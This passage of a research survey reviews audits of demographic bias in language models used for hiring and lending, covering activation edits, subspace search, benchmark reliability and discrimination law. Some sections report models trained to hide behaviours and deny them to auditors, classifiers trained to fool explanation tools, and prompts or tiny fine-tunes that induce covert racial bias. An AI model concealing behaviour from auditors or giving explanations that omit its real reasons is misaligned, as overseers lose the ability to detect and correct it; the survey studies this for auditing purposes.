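With some individual instructions, the gap in Mistral reached almost 15 points. Female candidates also did better than male ones, usually by a smaller margin.

The gap grew most in the two models that became most selective. Under the simple prompts, all four models interviewed more than 85 per cent of candidates, so few were close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision. The realistic prompts may have increased the name's influence, or they may have moved more candidates close to the threshold and exposed an influence that the high interview rates had hidden. Comparing the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits in the two settings would help to separate these explanations, but the study compares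 interview rates.

Karvonen and Marks could test only the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the developers don't publish the models' parameters. With the Meta details and one-word answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. They report that this gap vanished when the models wrote a short explanation before answering, and returned when the top-10-per-cent rule was added. This fits Gemini well, but GPT-4o's average gap was still 3.9 points with an explanation and rose only to 4.6 with the rule. Both tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the rule.

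Karvonen and Marks looked for signs of the bias in the written explanations, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning turned on and a milder selectivity rule. It changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic cues changed, again without mentioning those cues. For one CV, it noted that the candidate had mainly military experience and that the CV needed polish, whether the name was Tamika Williams or Todd Baker. It accepted Williams despite these concerns but cited them as reasons to reject Baker.

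Even when Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The average gap was about 7.6 points in both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so this test alone doesn't establish that the models were responding to race.

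### Which direction, and how large?

Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the preference for Black and female candidates. They deleted that language, but the gaps in the commercial models hardly changed. A prompt about Palantir jobs in Texas also produced gaps favoring the same groups.

Later audits mostly agree on the direction but find smaller effects. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every newer model they tested either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by at most 3.01 points. Their prompts gave the company, job title and location but no text about the company's culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.37 points in their study, compared with an average of 8.4 in the Meta test. The CVs also differed, but naming an employer evidently does not always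 produce a large gap.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. In ten of these models, which were compared with their base versions, the additional training had enlarged all three effects. In Olmo-3-32B, it also shifted the internal representations of gender and race towards hiring in the later layers, and the representation of disability slightly away from it. An auditor who checks or corrects only race and gender could miss the penalty for disability.

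### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for their edit using the synthetic decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues instead of the CVs. They averaged each group's activations over all tokens. Then, while the model read the CVs, they moved its activations to the midpoints for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

The edit brought the gaps, averaged over the four instructions, below 2.5 points in every model and setting tested, and usually below 1 point. With individual instructions, Gemma-3 12B still had a racial gap of 4.5 points in the college test and a gender gap of 5.4 points in the Meta test. In the college test, the edit reduced Mistral's average gap from 7.6 points to 1.0 point in favor of the other group. Since the race direction came from separate data, the smaller gap after removing it makes it more likely that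 the models inferred race from the colleges.

Karvonen and Marks measured the loss in general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Scores fell by 0.10 percentage points in Mistral, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. Deleting the directions entirely had worked in early trials on Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

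The edit changed average interview rates by at most 1.8 points under the simple prompts. Under the realistic ones, the rate fell by 6.8 points in Mistral and rose by 13.5 in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole rise in Gemma-3 12B. Raising White candidates to the original rate for Black candidates would have increased the average by only about 5 points, so the rest must be some other effect of the edit.

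They also explored whether models' internals could predict which apparently fair models would become biased in realistic prompts. Models with more race and gender features among those that most affected the decision seemed to show larger gaps later. But they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### Searching for a race subspace

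In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of the activations that, if changed, would make the model decide as if the applicant had a different name. They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

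Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes the two. The network adds the hidden values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Inputs $(0,1)$ give hidden values of about $(-0.34,0.94)$, while $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60,1.28)$. Copying the first hidden value from the $(1,1)$ run into the $(0,1)$ run gives $0.60+0.94-1.8=-0.26$, so the output stays "false", although changing the first input to 1 should make it "true". If we undo the rotation before copying, the first coordinate is the first input, and copying it gives the right output.

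In a real model, no one knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it through training. For a target application $t$ and a source application $s$, Nguyen and Tan replace the target's activation with

$$H(t)'=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_RH(s)$$

$P_R$ keeps the part of the activation inside a candidate race subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The correct answer is the model's own decision on an application with the target's qualifications and the source's name. Training adjusts $R$ so that the patched model gives this answer as often as possible. Because the source applicant may have different qualifications, patching a subspace that also encodes qualifications would often produce the wrong answer.

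Nguyen and Tan tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. They randomised the applicants' qualifications and used 100 names for each of four racial groups. Gemma admitted 26 per cent more White than Black applicants, and Llama hired 60 per cent more Asian than White applicants. Asking the models to be fair did not help. A simple instruction not to discriminate made Gemma's admissions decisions more unequal and lowered the average acceptance rate by 25 percentage points, and other instructions led Gemma to reject everyone.

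Gemma's best subspaces, at the last token of the prompt, reproduced the correct decision 85 per cent of the time for admissions and 84 per cent for hiring, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They had about a quarter of the activation's dimensions (500 of 2,048). Llama's best result was just over 70 per cent, with 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions.

To remove race from the decision, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured inequality with a bias score, which compares the model's decisions when the same qualifications appear under names from the four groups. The score is zero when the decisions always agree and 50 when the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The table shows acceptance rates in per cent before and after averaging.

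| Task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58.0 → 59.5 | 49.8 → 62.8 | 51.8 → 61.8 | 62.0 → 57.5 | 13.5 → 5.8 |
| Gemma, hiring | 63.8 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 67.5 | 62.3 → 67.3 | 69.5 → 66.0 | 8.6 → 5.3 |
| Llama, admissions | 56.0 → 50.0 | 51.3 → 52.8 | 51.5 → 54.8 | 50.5 → 56.0 | 14.2 → 9.6 |
| Llama, hiring | 83.0 → 19.8 | 65.8 → 68.8 | 78.8 → 54.5 | 50.0 → 84.5 | 26.8 → 37.8 |

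Averaging reduced the bias score by more than half for Gemma's admissions and by about a third for its hiring and for Llama's admissions, but it made Llama's hiring decisions worse. Deleting the subspace lowered Gemma's admissions score further, to 2.6. In hiring, deletion gave Gemma a perfect bias score of zero by making it reject everyone.

### When the correction overshoots

In three of the four tasks, averaging clearly reversed the largest original gap. Before averaging, Gemma admitted White applicants 12 points more often than Black applicants. Afterwards, it admitted Black applicants 5 points more often. In Llama's hiring task, Asian applicants went from a 33-point advantage over White applicants to a 65-point disadvantage.

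One explanation is that the learned subspace had more influence than race normally has. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. For example, if changing the name raises the log-odds of acceptance by 1.0, the subspace might contribute 1.5 and the rest −0.5. Averaging out the subspace would leave the −0.5 and reverse the gap.

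Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that distributed alignment search often selects such parts when it is trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective and the one Nguyen and Tan used. At the last state before the output, the learned part had a larger effect than the whole state on almost all tasks. Training the search to match the actual effect of changing the input instead removed most of the excess. Nguyen and Tan can't directly compare the learned part with the whole state in the same way, because copying a whole activation also copies the source applicant's qualifications.

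A subspace can appear to carry race even when it has no influence on the model's normal decisions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how this happens. Suppose activations are $(1,0)$ for group A and $(-1,0)$ for group B, and the score increases with the second coordinate and doesn't depend on the first, so both groups get the same score. Copying the component along the diagonal $(1,1)$ from B to A changes A's activation to $(0,-1)$, which lowers A's score by changing a coordinate that is normally zero. Averaging the two groups' components along the same diagonal gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ for A and $(-0.5,0.5)$ for B, so the attempted correction creates a bias.

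The reversals could also have a less troubling cause. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token, so later layers could still get information from the name's position in the prompt. If that information shifted decisions toward the opposite group, the shift would become visible once the edit removed the main effect.

### Why one edit transferred and the other mostly did not

Nguyen and Tan tested whether a subspace learned from admissions also worked for other tasks and prompt formats in Gemma. For hiring, it reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptance by only 4 points. But when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging lowered acceptance from about 41 per cent to 4 per cent. Learning the subspace from lists and applying it to ordinary sentences worked better, reducing the score from 10.9 to 6.4 with little change in acceptance.

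Gemma had favoured White names, but when the applicant's race was stated, it accepted only 19 per cent of applicants described as White, compared with 57 per cent of those described as Black. Averaging the race subspace reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire activation worked almost as well, so the improvement wasn't specific to that subspace. Using the admissions subspace made Llama hire everyone.

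Karvonen and Marks knew of this poor transfer and deliberately learned their directions from one kind of prompt and tested them on another. Their edit worked across CVs, companies and college cues. Several differences could explain the better result:

- They edited one direction for race and one for gender, while Nguyen and Tan averaged 500 or 1,000 dimensions, which may also have carried information about qualifications.
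- They calculated the directions from group averages instead of training them to change decisions.
- They edited every token and layer, so the name had fewer ways around the edit.
- Their models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 3 billion, and they compared two racial groups instead of four.

These two studies don't show which difference mattered. Running both methods on the same model and prompts would help. The comparison should also judge both methods' effects on acceptance rates by the same standard, since the edit that transferred well also greatly increased Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate.

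### What one midpoint can hide

If neutralising race closes a gap without other damage, race was influencing the decisions, but the model did not necessarily penalise one group. Suppose an applicant's position $s$ along the race direction is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the edit sets $s$ to zero for everyone. The table shows three ways a later layer might use $s$.

| Added to the score | A's lead before the edit | Change for A | Change for B |
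|---|---|---|---|
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, a bonus for A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, a penalty for B | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| $s$, a bonus and a penalty | 2 | −1 | +1 |

All three models have the same gap before the edit and none after it, so only the separate changes for A and B distinguish them.

Nguyen and Tan report each group's acceptance rate before and after removal in their main results. Karvonen and Marks emphasise the gap between groups, give the change in the overall interview rate, and put each group's rate in their appendix. The percentages below are those rates averaged over the four instructions for the Meta prompts.

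| Model | White candidates | Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 → 33.2 | 45.5 → 32.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 → 79.5 | 80.7 → 79.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 → 86.5 | 85.1 → 86.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 → 66.9 | 58.6 → 67.1 |

The gap nearly closed in all four models, but in different ways. In Mistral, almost all of the change came from fewer interviews for Black candidates. The same happened in the test with General Motors details and the top-10-per-cent rule, where the rate fell by 5 points for Black candidates and barely moved for White candidates. This looks like the first row of the previous table, with a bonus for Black candidates and no penalty for White ones. In Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose for both groups, by 19 points for White candidates and 9 points for Black candidates.

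But these changes may include side effects of the edit as well as the correction. If the edit made Mistral about 7 points stricter with everyone and moved each group's acceptance rate 6 points towards the other's, the results would look much the same. An auditor could check this by moving each application to its own group's mean instead of the midpoint. This keeps the average racial signal but disturbs the activations in a similar way, so any change in acceptance would be a side effect.

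The auditor should compare margins as well as decisions. With $M$ as the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, the change for each group is

$$\Delta_A=\overline{M(x_A^{\text{mid}})-M(x_A^{\text{own}})},\qquad \Delta_B=\overline{M(x_B^{\text{mid}})-M(x_B^{\text{own}})}$$

The superscripts give the destination of the edit, and the bars denote averages over applications. A further check would be to move everyone to A's mean and then to B's, since the model may not treat the midpoint between the two groups as neutral. In the mortgage experiment, where pushes in opposite directions had very unequal effects, these measurements could show whether the asymmetry also appears within the range that real names produce.

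Even separate changes can miss a penalty that the model cancels internally. In the earlier three-unit network, a penalty and its compensation both depend on group membership, so neutralising it before the hidden layer removes both and no one's score changes. An auditor has to edit or patch the two units separately to find the penalty and the compensation.

An auditor should also test for stereotyping after editing the model, because Sun and colleagues found more stereotyped word pairings in a model that represented race less.

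## Checking the methods on models with a known bias

In the mortgage and hiring experiments, nobody knew in advance whether the models processed the two groups unequally, so the results can't show whether the methods were right. To check a method, researchers need models in which they have planted a bias. They also need comparable models without the bias, because a method that flags every model would pass any test that used only biased models.

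Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of models with a hidden asymmetry and 30 per cent of models without one. If 10 models in every 100 have the asymmetry, the method flags 9 of those and 27 of the others, so three out of four alarms are false. Testing a method on models with a known bias can reveal these error rates, but such tests are rare. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on models' internals lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks provide elsewhere in machine learning.

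### Professors and nurses

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies that records each person's occupation and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it to build a severely biased linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

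They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent. These figures imply that it correctly identified the profession of about 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

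To find the cause, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders throughout the model and estimated how much the classifier's predictions would change if each feature were set to zero. They found 67 influential features. After looking at the texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero. The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced test, where the ideal score for gender is 50.

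| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Features worked much better than neurons, even though the researchers gave the neurons an advantage by using the balanced data to pick the ones that contributed most to predicting gender.

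However, the people who sorted the features had planted the bias and knew that gender was the unwanted signal, which an auditor would not know. They could have repeated the search on the classifier trained on balanced data to see how many features they would call irrelevant when there was little bias to find. The experiment also tests whether a classifier uses gender, not whether its features for men and women match. The biased classifier's answers on the balanced data already showed its bias, so it did not have output parity.

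### From experiment to benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned this experiment into an automatic test, Spurious Correlation Removal, and applied it to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. A program finds the features that contribute most to predicting the unwanted attribute, sets them to zero, and measures how much accuracy the biased classifier regains. Nobody retrains the classifier. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that it regains all the accuracy lost to the bias, and 0 means that it regains none:

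$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{removed}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

By this formula, the removal of 55 features in the table would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)\approx0.86$.

A related test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the features most important for recognising one profession and checks whether the probe for that profession gets worse while the probes for other professions do not. This test doesn't require a planted correlation.

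These tests also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran them on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which argues that a sparse autoencoder that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Because the true features were known, Chanin could include a perfect dictionary that contained thousands of them at exactly the right strengths. On Spurious Correlation Removal, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries when ten features were removed. When 500 were removed, better dictionaries generally scored worse (rank correlation −0.64).

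Targeted Probe Perturbation also failed. When ten features were removed, its scores were unrelated to the quality of the dictionary. The scores did correlate with quality (0.42) when the test used features too rare for the dictionaries to be expected to contain, although there should have been no relationship in that case. Chanin recommends against using either test. A high score at removing gender bias is therefore not a good reason for an auditor to trust a dictionary to find gender features.

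### Planted biases in language models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions favoured diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, others favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and others favoured low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the training data had 1,500 cases with patients from the group, where the target was the biased answer, and 500 cases with other patients, where the target was the original answer.

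Another language model then audited 163 models that had reliably learned a bias. For each one, the auditor received ten of the model's biased answers, put its own questions to the model and wrote a description of the likely bias. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. In some audits, the auditor could also request sparse autoencoder features, lists of words derived from the activations at each layer, or answers produced while the model was steered towards honesty.

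The auditor did best on race and worst on age. All three internal tools improved its scores for race, but steering lowered its scores for age by 0.21 points. When the auditor could only ask questions, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Results also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. The word lists revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their general chat ability. A detection rate from one set of models with planted biases may therefore not apply to another.

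Every model in the audit had a planted bias, so the results cannot show how often the auditor would wrongly report bias in a fair model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did compare specially trained models with the original. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the gender from a conversation. Features or likely words read from the trained models' middle layers improved its guesses. The same readings from the original Gemma did not help and sometimes made the guesses worse.

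This is good evidence that the readings reflected what the training had added. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, a simple method that didn't use the model's internals worked better. The researchers wrote the opening of an answer that would reveal the secret and let the model finish it, which exposed the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. They averaged the results for the male and female versions, so it is unclear whether both were equally easy to detect.

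The question an auditor asks can cause false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and triage included sets of candidates who varied in quality but all had names associated with the same race and gender. When asked to choose the purpose of the request from a list, the models labelled 74 per cent of these sets as fairness tests, compared with 70 per cent of the sets that did vary race.

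They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to test their statistics. They recovered a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero. They could reliably detect gaps of 0.25 or more, while the largest gap earlier research had reported for rankings was 0.067. This tested their analysis of the decisions, not a method for reading activations. An internal audit also needs to establish how large an asymmetry its method could miss, because a finding of no asymmetry means little without that information.

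### Probes that memorise

A probe can learn a task that the model has not learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model cannot have encoded these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, probes with hidden layers were about as accurate as linear probes but much less selective.

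A linear probe can easily memorise which names belong to which group. The mortgage experiment used 30 names, and in a space of 29 or more dimensions, a linear probe can generally separate any 15 points from the other 15. If the same names appear in the training and test applications, a probe could score nearly 100 per cent on race by memorising the names. It could do equally well on two made-up groups that each mix Black and White names. An auditor should therefore train a probe on made-up groups as a control, and test the real probe on names left out of its training data.

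### Patching through an inactive path

As the example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* in the previous section showed, patching can change a decision through a path the model doesn't normally use. Patching that example's two coordinates separately exposes the problem, because neither patch changes the decision. Copying the first coordinate, which encodes the group, has no effect because the score doesn't depend on it, and copying the second replaces zero with zero. In a real network, an auditor can split the patched direction into the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and the part that affects its output, then patch only the second part. If the effect disappears, the original patch probably worked through an inactive path.

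Researchers disagree about how to interpret this check. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the paper's definition of an illusion also rules out intuitively correct explanations, and that its examples from real models resulted from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, one of the methods criticized in the paper. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the subspace is meaningless.

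An auditor can avoid some of this dispute by running the same search on two arbitrary groups of White names. If that search finds a subspace that changes decisions as much as the race subspace does, the race subspace is weak evidence that the model uses race.

### Models trained to look fair

A developer might also train a model to hide its use of a protected attribute. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took classifiers that had already been trained and continued the training with an extra penalty. In simplified form, the new objective was

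$$L_{\text{new}}=L+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right\rVert$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $a$ is the protected attribute. The penalty makes the loss insensitive to tiny changes in $a$. Several popular explanation tools then ranked the attribute as unimportant, although accuracy barely changed and the classifiers could still discriminate.

For example, suppose $a$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the score drops by two points as $a$ passes 0.5 but is flat everywhere else. The gradient is zero for both groups, but changing an applicant's group from A to B lowers their score by two points. Swapping the attribute would reveal this dependence.

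The same weakness affects methods that use gradients to estimate the results of patching, such as the one Chandna and colleagues used to trace bias through GPT-2 and Llama 2. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimated the effects of components in the earliest layers, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything. They instead used gradients at ten points between the original and patched activations. This would also be more likely to catch a sudden drop. Running the full patch on the most important components, and on a random sample of the rest, is safer still.

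Training a model not to admit to a behaviour can also make internal tools less useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and to deny them. An auditing model that could only chat with them identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which generated many different texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent, while honesty steering lowered it to 22.3 per cent. Internal tools helped with some of the easier models, but often made the auditor worse on those trained more strongly not to confess.

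These success rates also don't account for false alarms, because the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Under the same rule, an auditor looking for demographic bias could list ten groups and succeed if the model was biased about one of them.

### Planting an asymmetry under equal decisions

In all these experiments, the planted bias or secret affected what the model said or decided. No published experiment appears to have planted an unequal process in a model that makes equal decisions, which is the case an internal audit is meant to catch.

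Such an experiment could start with an open-weight model that already scores matched loan applications equally. Researchers would train a small set of extra weights in the middle layers to lower the approval margin by a chosen amount when the name suggests group B. They would then freeze those weights and train another set in later layers to make the margins equal again. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly froze the weights that produced their models' hidden behaviour while they trained others to conceal it. If switching off the later weights lowers only group B's margins, the model contains the same kind of penalty and compensation as the three-unit network described earlier.

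The researchers would need to confirm output parity on names and prompts that they had not used in training. They would also need three kinds of comparison model:

- **The original model**, to show how often the method flags a model that nobody has altered.
- **A balanced model** with the same penalty and compensation for both groups. A method that flags it has detected the use of race, but not unequal use.
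- **A placebo model** with a penalty and compensation tied to a hobby. A method that flags it may be detecting traces of the extra training.

Whoever runs the methods should not know which models have a planted penalty, and should fix the threshold for an alarm in advance. The planted penalties should range from large to very small, to show how small a penalty each method can detect. The experiment also needs many models. If a method raises no false alarms on 20 symmetric models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 symmetric models with no false alarms.

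A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on ordinary models. Passing would not guarantee success on them, though, because their asymmetries may be spread over many layers instead of confined to two known places.

### What each method can detect

None of these methods has yet passed a test like this one, so the entries below describe what each can detect in principle. Steering needs realistic strengths, for the reasons given in the mortgage section, and feature matching depends on the quality of the dictionary.

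| Method | Attribute present | Features unpaired | Unequal effect on decisions | Access needed | Control required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute swap | Only if the output changes | No | Only if it survives to the output | Answers, preferably with scores | Swaps between names from the same group |
| Distance between activations | Yes | No | No | Read activations | Same-group swaps |
| Probe | Yes | No | No | Read activations | Random labels and unseen names |
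| Feature matching | Yes | Yes | Only if the auditor also removes the paired features | Read activations, plus a trained dictionary | Same-group swaps and several dictionaries |
| Gradient estimates of patching | No | No | Estimate only | Activations and gradients | Full patches on a sample of components |
| Steering in both directions | No | No | Yes | Change activations | Random vectors of equal length |
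| Patching in both directions | No | No | Yes | Change activations | Same-group pairs |
| Patching a learned subspace | Only if the model uses it | No | Yes, but perhaps through an inactive path | Change activations, plus training | The same search on arbitrary groups |
| Erasure to a midpoint | Only if the model uses it | No | Yes, if reported for each group | Change activations | Moving each group to its own mean |

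## Whether unequal processing matters when decisions are equal

Suppose an auditor uses a method that passes such a test to show that a lending model takes a point off the score of every applicant in group B and then adds it back. This doesn't affect any loan decision. Two people who accept the finding could still disagree about whether the lender has anything to fix, because they may have different expectations of how the model will behave in future or different ideas of what equal treatment means.

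### Judging the decisions alone

Applicants receive a decision, an interest rate and perhaps an explanation. If these would have been the same under any name, it is hard to identify anyone the model has wronged. No experiment can refute this moral argument, but it depends on which outputs the lender uses. A lender that acts only on a yes or no can ignore a small shift in the margin, but the same shift affects applicants if the lender also uses the margin to set interest rates or sends narrow approvals to a human reviewer.

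Defenders of this view add that models need demographic knowledge, and the evidence for this is good. A medical model has to know a patient's sex to interpret a haemoglobin reading, and Sun and colleagues found more stereotyped word pairings in a model that represented race less. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* also accepts that demographic representations may support legitimate personalisation, and that suppressing them may make a model worse at other tasks. However, this only justifies representing the attribute, but not processing it unequally. The balanced five-unit network kept track of group membership and gave it equal weight for both groups.

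Another objection is that anyone who can freely alter a network's activations can make it do almost anything. The very strong pushes in the mortgage experiment are open to this objection, but Tripathy and Buckmann also tried two changes that an ordinary user or customer could make.

In one experiment, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, repeatedly rewrote the mortgage underwriter's instructions to find wording that would lower approvals for Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names about the same. Gemma-3-12B refuses a plain request to deny Black applicants, so the wording had to be indirect. The table shows the best prompt from each of four searches and the percentage of applications approved in 500 new pairs.

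| What the prompt favours | Mentions names? | White-associated names | Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", judged partly by name and region | Yes | 37.6 | 10.0 |
| Names and locations typical of the area's successful homeowners | Yes | 24.4 | 2.8 |
| "Professional pedigree" | No | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Borrowers who seem familiar and dependable | No | 19.6 | 17.8 |

Tripathy and Buckmann stress that none of these prompts explicitly asks for racial bias. But the two with the largest gaps tell the model to judge applicants by their names, which comes close to asking for it. The third prompt is more worrying, because a lender might write something like it without meaning to discriminate.

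For the other change, the researchers added 5,888 trainable parameters to one layer of the 12-billion-parameter model. They trained these on 500 pairs of applications to reject applicants with Black-associated names and leave decisions on applicants with White-associated names unchanged. The training cost less than a dollar in computing, and the bias carried over to names that were not in the training data. The model must therefore have already grouped the names by race, or by something correlated with race, such as class. But the researchers trained it to discriminate, so the result doesn't show that it already tended to.

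Both experiments need a comparison. The researchers could repeat them with two arbitrary lists of White names, and again with the races reversed. If a gap is much easier to produce between racial groups than between the arbitrary lists, or in one direction than in the other, the model has a weakness that its equal decisions did not reveal.

### Reasons to look inside

A lender can't test every prompt its model will receive, and Karvonen and Marks found that racial gaps appeared when they made hiring prompts more realistic. If internal asymmetry could predict which models would start making unequal decisions, it would matter even to people who care only about decisions. Whether it can is an empirical question, and Karvonen and Marks's attempt at such a prediction was inconclusive.

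An internal measure would also have to do better than testing more kinds of prompt. Vladimirova and colleagues favour improving the output tests and propose Fairness Cards, short reports in which auditors state what kinds of prompt they used and how they swapped the attribute, scored the answers and counted refusals. Auditors often discard refusals as missing data, so a model that refuses one group more often can still pass. Safety filters around a deployed model also affect who gets an answer, and an audit of the model's activations would miss them.

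Companies can also use a model's internal vectors directly for search or ranking, and equal written answers don't show that those results are equal too. But an auditor can also test these outputs by swapping the attribute, as Chen and colleagues did with retrieval models. Internal tests would be most useful to a developer who releases a model without knowing how customers will use its vectors.

The remaining argument is that unequal processing is wrong in itself. If a loan officer took a point off every Black applicant's score and a supervisor always added it back, no applicant would lose a loan because of it, but most people would still want the officer to stop. Part of their objection would be practical, because the supervisor might be away one day. Similarly, further training or compression can change a model so that its internal biases no longer cancel out.

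The other part is the officer's low opinion of Black applicants. A network's weights probably don't express an attitude, so the comparison with a model fails if the wrong lies in the officer's attitude, though it holds if the wrong lies in applying different rules to different groups. Experiments can show whether a model applies different rules, but they can't settle where the wrong lies.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

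The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes two theories of discrimination under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Disparate treatment requires proof of intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that Congress later wrote the theory into the statute.

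A disparate-impact case compares results across groups of real applicants. A model can pass every attribute swap and still have a disparate impact, for example by relying on credit scores that are lower on average in one group. How the model reaches its decisions matters less in such a case, though *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is a partial exception. Black employees passed a written promotion test less often than white employees, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this overall result did not excuse the test, because it had excluded individual employees from promotion.

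The penalty in the three-unit network excludes nobody, because each applicant gets the point back. The reasoning in *Teal* applies more closely to a case where the compensation works only on average. GPT-5.4-mini's hiring decisions may be an example, because reversals in both directions nearly cancelled out.

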